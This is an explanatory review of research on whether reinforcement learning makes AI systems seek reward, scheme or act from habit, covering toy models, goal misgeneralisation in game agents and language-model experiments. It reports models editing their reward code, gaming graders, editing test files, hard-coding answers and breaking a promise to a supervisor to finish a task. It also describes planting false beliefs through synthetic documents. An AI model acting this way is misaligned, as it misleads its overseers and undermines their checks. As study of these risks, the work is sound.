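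Speed could matter because a schemer has to work out that reward serves its goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step and a specialised habit can skip even more of the reasoning. One reader objected that slowness counts against a motive only if it lowers the reward, which would make speed part of fitness. The response was that this is true of penalties for long answers. But a network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence each time it runs, so slow reasoning may be hard to learn even without a penalty. A schemer could also save time by relying on habits in familiar situations, which weakens the argument from speed.

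### What the model has already learned

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) shows how a small difference at the start of training can determine which of two equally successful ways of thinking an AI ends up using. In one version, the AI has three ways of thinking. One usually fails the task, while the other two, "aligned" and "misaligned", succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Training adjusts how often the AI uses each, through the same softmax policy gradient that made the agent in the corridor more likely to go right.

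Suppose the AI begins with aligned thinking 12% of the time, misaligned thinking 8% of the time and ineffective thinking the other 80%. For simplicity, assume ineffective thinking always fails and the other two always succeed. Aligned and misaligned thinking earn the same reward, but the AI uses aligned thinking more often, so aligned thinking gets the larger update and becomes even more common.

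| Stage of training | Aligned | Misaligned | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Failures down to 1% | 89% | 10% | 1% |

If the starting shares of aligned and misaligned thinking were swapped, the final shares would be swapped too. The success rate would rise in exactly the same way, so a developer could not use it to tell which AI was which.

A real algorithm learns from a limited number of attempts, so when two motives earn the same reward, chance can decide which one the AI ends up using more. If the AI happens to use misaligned thinking more often in the first few attempts, training may strengthen it enough that it stays more common.

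Geodesic also considers unequal rewards. Honest work earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. If the AI seldom cheats at first, it learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Starting with a good motive therefore only delays the switch if another motive earns more. A schemer that sometimes misjudges whether it is in training, and misbehaves there, would earn a little less than an honest AI, so training could eventually select against scheming.

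These models describe only a few probabilities, and Geodesic says they don't prove that language models learn in the same way. They do show why what a model learns before reinforcement learning could matter. Turner came to the same view about models that have already read about reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that when the reward doesn't favour any one motive, developers may be able to encourage a good one without lowering the AI's score. In a simulated business negotiation, for example, cooperation, flattery and subtle pressure might all close the same deal. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive, and that such training might change what a model says about its motives without changing the motives.

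Training could also change an AI's beliefs while leaving its motive the same. Suppose an AI that wants to do what its developers want gets a low score for refusing to write the expected answers into a program. It might come to care about the score, or it might conclude that the developers want the answers written in. Convincing it that they don't should change its behaviour only in the second case.

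### Varied tasks and the growth of reward-seeking

A kludge of narrow motives works well if the AI has a suitable one for every task. When the AI meets a new kind of task, it may know what would score well but have no narrow motive that leads it to act on that knowledge. Training then strengthens any more general motive that leads it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a kludge could still be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because the AI would need only one narrow motive for each.

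*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this argument into a mathematical toy model. It counts an AI as reward-seeking if the AI habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward as an end or as a means. The model therefore covers both reward-seekers and schemers without distinguishing between them.

Let p be the probability that the AI reasons about reward on a given attempt. Let S be its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it relies on habits suited to that task. Its expected reward is

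pS + (1 − p)L.

Training raises p when S is greater than L. It also raises S and L, each in proportion to how often the AI practises the corresponding approach. S and L can reach the same maximum, so the AI could in principle learn to perform perfectly without ever thinking about reward.

With a single task and a small p, the AI practises its task-specific habits far more than reasoning about reward, so the habits may catch up before that reasoning becomes common. Reasoning about reward prevails if its early advantage is large and the habits improve slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them.

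More tasks help reward-seeking if the tendency to think about reward carries over from one task to another and the specific habits don't. By a rough calculation, each policy-gradient update lowers 1/p by about the learning rate times S − L while p is small. Suppose p starts at 0.001, so 1/p is 1,000, and updates on one task lower 1/p by a total of 20 before the habits catch up. With that task alone, 1/p falls only to 980 and reward-seeking stays rare. If half of every update carries over to each of the other tasks, about 100 tasks multiply the effect by 50, which is enough for reward-seeking to take over. If p starts at 0.0001, it takes about 1,000 tasks.

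In the simulations, plotting the number of tasks needed against the starting probability gives a nearly straight line when both scales are logarithmic. A similar pattern appears when the tasks vary in difficulty and in how similar they are. Some of these simulations use rescaled values to keep the numbers manageable, so they don't predict how many tasks a real language model would need.

The result depends on reward-seeking being more skilful on average than the specific habits and carrying over at least as well. The toy model also assumes that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all, that effects from different tasks add up, and that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help an AI that is thinking about reward. The last assumption is unrealistic, but dropping it would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

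Some readers thought the model should account for the effort of learning or using each skill. If reasoning about reward only helps an AI that already has the right habits, it might not be worth that effort. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour many kinds of general ability, and should favour reasoning about reward only if it improves scores.

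*Physics of RL* proposes to test this by training language models to have a known starting tendency to reason about reward, then giving them different numbers of tasks where such reasoning helps. Until someone measures these quantities, the model gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking from varied training, but no estimate of how much more.

### Counting possible motives

Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers comes from a counting argument. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal that gives it a reason to score well now, whereas a reward-seeker has to want something fairly specific. Many more possible schemers than reward-seekers therefore earn high reward, so training should produce a schemer if nothing else favours the alternatives.

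Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. There are 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers, and in one experiment a network trained on 992 of them. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 gets most of the others wrong, so counting suggests that the network will too. But networks do learn to add. They are also capable of learning the bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training avoids such networks.

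Counting motives also requires a way to measure the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint. The phrase "random motive" is at least as vague, since it also doesn't specify how to make the random choice.

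Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this version is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that people could have made the same argument about networks that fail on new data.

Others defend counting as weak evidence. A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities by almost any reasonable measure. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author agreed that a count is some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train AI.

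Geodesic's toy model suggests another reason for caution. Suppose an AI starts with a hundred scheming motives, each active 0.1% of the time, and one reward-seeking motive, active 5% of the time. Together, the scheming motives are active twice as often as reward-seeking. But if all the motives earn the same reward, each update strengthens reward-seeking fifty times as much as any single scheming motive, and reward-seeking eventually dominates. This could change if the scheming motives shared most of their reasoning, because training would then strengthen them together.

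The comparison with addition also has a weakness. Researchers confirmed that networks can add by giving them new problems with known answers, but they have no equally direct way to check a motive, since all three families can behave alike in training. Belrose and Pope doubt that there is any hidden goal to find. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that a goal is our summary of them. Mallen and Shlegeris could largely agree, since they also use motives to describe behaviour. But we still need to predict which habits will prevail in an unfamiliar situation, which Belrose and Pope accept is an open question.

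### Reflection after training

Oliver Habryka praised the behavioral selection model but objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. An AI that can think about its own aims might change them for reasons largely unrelated to past reward. Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motives and wished the original essay had made this clearer.

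Reward-seeking may be especially likely to change. A reward-seeker that starts work where it knows nobody computes a reward might act as if it were still in training, or fall back on other motives. It might also ask itself what it really wants, and Redwood Research thinks the answer would be hard to predict. If one copy of the AI adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it would have a reason to pass the goal on to other copies, for example through shared memory files. A copy that cares only about its current reward has much less reason to spread or protect that motive. A long-term goal might therefore become common after arising only once, even if training had favoured reward-seeking.

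Another reader asked what happens to the model if an AI keeps learning during deployment. The reply was to choose a moment during deployment and trace what has given each motive its influence by then. This works for further training by reward, and the graph can also include shared memory. It is harder to apply to reflection, because nobody yet knows what an AI would come to want by reasoning about its own aims.

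## Experiments that separate goal from reward in small agents

To find out which of several equally rewarded motives an agent has, researchers train it where two possible goals always coincide, then test it where the two goals require different actions. The corridor with the coin is a simplified version of one such experiment, which uses a video game called CoinRun.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the behaviour was consistent across ten training runs, according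 to the 2022 conference version.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming because the reward function was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

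An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its coin count can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and compared the trained agent with a program that made only random rightward moves and jumps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the random program in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because the two teams used different baselines.

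Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which is strong evidence that it wasn't using the sight of the coin to navigate.

A small change to the training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent missed it much less often, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level during testing. These changes kept the same reward function, but going right no longer always earned as much as going to the coin.

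This remedy may fail if the informative levels are too rare. If only one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the coin from the right-hand end, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret in any environment. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on varied levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

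### What the agent was heading for

An agent that ignores the coin might be trying to reach the wall, or it might just be moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right through it every time.

The training program also had a critic, which predicted future reward to help train the policy. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent ran past the place where the critic predicted the most reward, which was possible because the policy doesn't use these predictions when it acts. An agent that chose its actions by them, as R-Max does, should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

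In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to maximise its reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying. In the stepping-stone example of Marklund and colleagues, the designers mistakenly rewarded a means to the goal, whereas this agent learned to pursue keys even though it was rewarded only for opening chests.

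None of these agents received the reward as an input, so they couldn't notice during a test that their behaviour had stopped earning it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could notice this. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner often demonstrated the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order after the partner left.

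During testing, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it could see the penalties accumulating. An agent that pursued reward and understood the penalties would have stopped following. But this agent had never encountered a misleading partner, so it may not have learned what a run of penalties meant. The result shows that receiving reward as an input doesn't by itself make an agent pursue it.

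Shah and colleagues found this case in an existing system, but they designed many of their other examples to produce misgeneralisation. Examples designed this way show that misgeneralisation can happen, but they don't measure how common it is.

### Several goals in one network

Later work found that an agent's behaviour may not fit a single wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner at test even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in that corner.

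Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. They conclude that the agent's network pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

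They also found 11 channels, or grids of numbers inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these numbers with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network could send the agent towards a spot with no cheese, though not to every spot the researchers chose. This is better evidence of something like an internal goal than behaviour alone, because the researchers changed where the agent went without changing the maze.

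Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether training history can predict such preferences. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and trained most of them again on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. One score per object, estimated from some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time.

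In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at 0, and the agent learns about each feature equally fast.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
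| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the black cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 0.5 to each of its features. The agent still values red, although red no longer earns anything. It values crosses more than it would after either stage alone, and it has learned less about black than it would have from the second stage alone. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their trained agents. The full model also allows the agent to learn some features faster than others and to confuse features with one another. After fitting the model only to agents trained in one stage, they could use it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages.

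Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An agent's learned goal therefore seems to depend on details of the objects and the training as well as on the reward. Brown and Young tested only one kind of network and one algorithm, with a single training run for each agent.

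### A causal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that could apply to all these agents. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action that guaranteed the same outcome would be just as good for the agent.

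This definition of intention excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect. The definition includes means as well as ends, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off first.

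An agent may act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The formal definition therefore requires a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative as good, where no smaller set would be enough. An outcome can be intended only if the agent's decision affects it and it affects what the agent values. Everitt and colleagues use the same condition for instrumental goals.

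Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent always chooses the best policy after any such guarantee, and departs from the alternative only when it gains from departing. Real agents meet these conditions approximately at best.

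Ward and colleagues applied the test to the published CoinRun results. The original agent kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions stopped running to the end when the coin was nearer, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

The second conclusion leaves open whether the coin was an end in itself or a means to reward, because an agent with the signal policy would also intend to get the coin. A test like the corridor's switch test could distinguish these possibilities, but the CoinRun experiments didn't include one, since the coin gave the reward wherever it was.

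Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said the word, but not when the user said "apple". When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended the user to get help.

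Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. With a language model, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without changing what the model knows or how it interprets the request.

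### Goals and habits

An agent that passes these tests might still be acting only from habit. Shah and colleagues accept this, since they count a task as a goal if the agent's behaviour performs it well, whether or not the agent represents the task internally. Other researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed an agent's behaviour is.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. They consider models that pursue a given goal with different degrees of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does. For a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

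0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's position predicts both behaviours equally well.

If the coin is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor, then on the first step the rightward policy scores 0 for the goal of reaching the coin, while the coin policy scores 0.69. The measure can therefore show that an agent isn't pursuing the coin. But the rightward policy scores 0.69, the highest possible score, for the goal of reaching the right-hand end, even though it may just be a habit of moving right.

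Langosco and colleagues tried to make this distinction by comparing two explanations of a path through a grid. Either an agent was heading for some square, or a "device" was responding in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. They constructed the paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained agent. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that knew only one route and otherwise moved at random.

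The result depends on which habits count as devices, and the devices here couldn't use their position in the grid. We could also reasonably call a table with a fixed move for every square a habit, and it too would lead to the old location from anywhere. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or an agent's internal mechanisms.

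An agent that lacks ability can also appear to lack a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's performance with what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities and 0 means it performs at random, so a model that is bad at measuring blocks can score 1 without building the tallest possible tower.

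Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids towards a goal, and examined its internal representations. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

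Researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from its internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. This makes it less likely that the model had simply learned a habit of moving in one direction. But the map doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the goal for its own sake or for a high score, because it would need the goal's location either way.

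## Experiments on whether language models pursue reward

Unlike an agent trained from scratch in a maze, a language model can read about how it is scored and act on that information, so researchers can test more directly whether it pursues reward. They have given models a chance to rewrite their own reward, counted how often models exploit flawed scoring, and changed what models believe the grader rewards.

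### A chance to rewrite the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks with flaws it could exploit. Early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics. A later task rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the program that computed its reward.

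The model that had been rewarded for smaller kinds of cheating edited the program in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. Turner, who argued in 2022 that training wouldn't make agents pursue reward for its own sake, cites a lower count of 8 in 33,000 and treats the result as support for his view. Tampering was rare by either count, but the comparison with the helpful model suggests that rewarding smaller kinds of cheating can lead to tampering that nobody rewarded.

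A low rate of tampering is also weak evidence that a model doesn't pursue reward. The model may not have detected the opportunity to tamper, and it could pursue reward by producing output that the grader scores highly, without changing the program.

### Gaming before and after reinforcement learning

Specification gaming is much more common than tampering. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model knows that the scoring program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Inventing an answer without reporting the empty file counts as gaming. In another setting, the model works in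 customer service and has to give each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones.

To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

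This is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes gaming more common, although part of the increase may reflect greater ability. In the task with the empty file, some of the earlier models had trouble getting far enough to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that had earned reward during training and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

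The motive is harder to establish. A model that invents a missing summary may want a high score, or it may be trying to give the user a complete set of answers. One of the multiple-choice settings comes closer to isolating reward, because the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that picks this answer isn't trying to be correct, but it may have taken the remark about points as an instruction. When the researchers told models not to use a specific exploit, all but one used it less, and the exception had rarely gamed the scoring before. Most of these models were therefore not putting a high score above everything else, unless they took the warning as a clue to what the grader would penalise.

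*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in simple grid puzzles, where leading models collected a high visible reward while doing worse on a hidden measure of safety. Training models directly on the visible reward increased that reward further but didn't improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the puzzle, so safe behaviour was no better evidence of a model's motives than unsafe behaviour.

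### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The corridor's switch test separates the reward signal from the coin, but it works only if the agent knows about the switch. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment that applies the same idea to language models. It changes what a model believes the grader rewards so that this conflicts with what somebody else wants, then measures which of the two the model follows.

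Stating the belief in the prompt, the text the model receives with its task, would be the simplest way to change what the model believes, but the model might not accept the claim. The beliefs in this experiment are false and often odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership has a strict policy on quotation marks. The model might also recognise the claim as part of a test and do whatever it thought the tester wanted.

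The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, all set in a world where the claim is true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as it had learned real facts in its original training. The documents describe what the grader or another party prefers but never show an AI complying, because a model trained on such examples might just copy them.

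Teaching a model a single belief was not enough to show whom it was trying to please. In a preliminary trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that a European Union regulation required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please users.

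To prevent this, the researchers give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. The first copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops. The second learns the reverse. Each party gets about 4,600 documents, matched for total length. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

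where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap. A model that simply likes comprehensions uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is 0.

The researchers repeated this with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices makes the code more correct. They tested cases where the grader conflicted with users, with OpenAI's leadership, or with EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

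Most comparisons use differences in log-odds rather than in the rates themselves, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11.

### Models with known aims

This kind of measure could be biased towards the grader whichever model was tested. To check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that party and collected examples, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own aim, and trained it to imitate the edited examples.

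On a set of short Python problems, every version had gaps in favour of the party it had learned to please. For example, when the researchers set the grader against users, the version that pleased the grader had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

The version trained to please users did less well, siding slightly with the grader on three other sets of tasks. Apollo Research attributes this to the original model's existing lean towards the grader and to training that took hold less firmly than in the other two versions. The training still moved the gap towards users on all four sets, so comparisons between versions of one model are more trustworthy than the size or sign of a single gap. These comparisons are also less affected by accidental differences between the documents, since every version reads the same ones.

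The researchers acknowledge that the planted aims may be shallow, because the models learned them by imitating a fairly small number of examples. A method that detects these aims might not detect one that developed over a long period of reinforcement learning.

### The trend across o3's training

The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. The checkpoints had no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every pair of parties, every style choice and both directions of belief. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

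On average over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the first checkpoint to the last, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or EU law. In each case, the estimated probability that the average gap had grown was 1.000 to three decimal places. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, though the one between users and EU law probably grew a little. The later checkpoints had therefore not simply become more responsive to any party the documents described.

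The trend was clear on the short Python problems, but much less clear on practice exercises that resemble ordinary programming work. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

One rival explanation is that the last checkpoint recalled the documents more often while it worked, and it did mention them more in its written reasoning. When the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, the average gap still grew. But this check used few answers. On each of the ten task sets that the researchers had added to their original four, it kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers.

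When the checkpoints did mention the documents, they nearly always mentioned the grader's preferences and hardly ever anyone else's. A model that pursues reward would do this, but so would one that associates writing code more with graders than with company leaders. The researchers suggested comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to coding, but had not yet done so. The whole trend also comes from a single training run of one model family.

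### The broken promise

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, an agent can finish its program only by using a restricted editing tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish.

One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

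| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would have broken the promise under both beliefs if it had pursued only a finished program, and the two percentages would have been reversed if it had pursued only the leadership's wishes. In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model's reasoning considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission of failure and concluded that the failing tests would count against the model. The model then made the promise and broke it.

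The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The other copy changed much more. It mostly stopped breaking the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting value. Apollo Research suspects this is because both sets discuss honesty and promises at length, which makes the model more inclined to be honest whichever party is said to want it. This effect should be similar in both copies of the model, so subtracting one rate from the other should largely cancel it out. The gap is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

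Judging by the starting rates, the documents in which the leadership demands honesty and the grader rewards finishing made the early checkpoint more honest but had little effect on the late one. We would expect this if the model had come to give more weight during training to what the grader rewards than to what the leadership wants.

In a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. Both tasks are similar to the scenarios in the documents, so they don't show how far the effect would extend to longer or less familiar work.

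### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Gaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped and never reasons about what earns reward. A model with many such tricks is more likely to be pursuing the reward they earn, so its gap should be larger.

Redwood Research supplied two models to test this, both trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

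The documents are about style and never mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain the increase. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood Research's impression that the first had absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned more openly about reward. These results are the best evidence that the method detects something reinforcement learning can produce, since the researchers didn't train either model to please a grader.

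The documents can also have side effects on the model being studied. In a task with an impossible test, the gpt-oss-120b version given the documents edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model did. But it made the test pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original, by writing the required wrong answer into its program. The researchers have not compared models before and after the documents on a wide range of unrelated prompts to check for other side effects.

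### When a model recognises the test

The researchers also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt. The o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader, so the method could detect an interest in reward. But the method didn't show the expected increase during training, and the early checkpoint had the larger gap in several versions of the test.

Some models treated the stated conflict as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such a model is seeking reward, but the measure would classify it as loyal to users. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, was especially sensitive to wording. When the user's message stated the conflict, it favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. When the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden task, it leaned slightly against the grader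 in both cases.

Apollo Research prefers the documents partly because they show the increase in reward-seeking that it expected, which on its own is close to a circular argument. A better reason to distrust the prompts is that the gap changes sign when someone adds a short label, which makes it a poor measure whatever the right answer is. Prompts do sometimes show the trend. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple setting in which a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

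A model might also realise that the documents are fake. The researchers used other language models to search about 80,000 answers for signs of this, and read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one answer in which a model considered whether what it had learned about the grader might be a trick. This is reassuring about the models they tested, but the search could only find doubts that a model had written down, and more capable models may be harder to fool.

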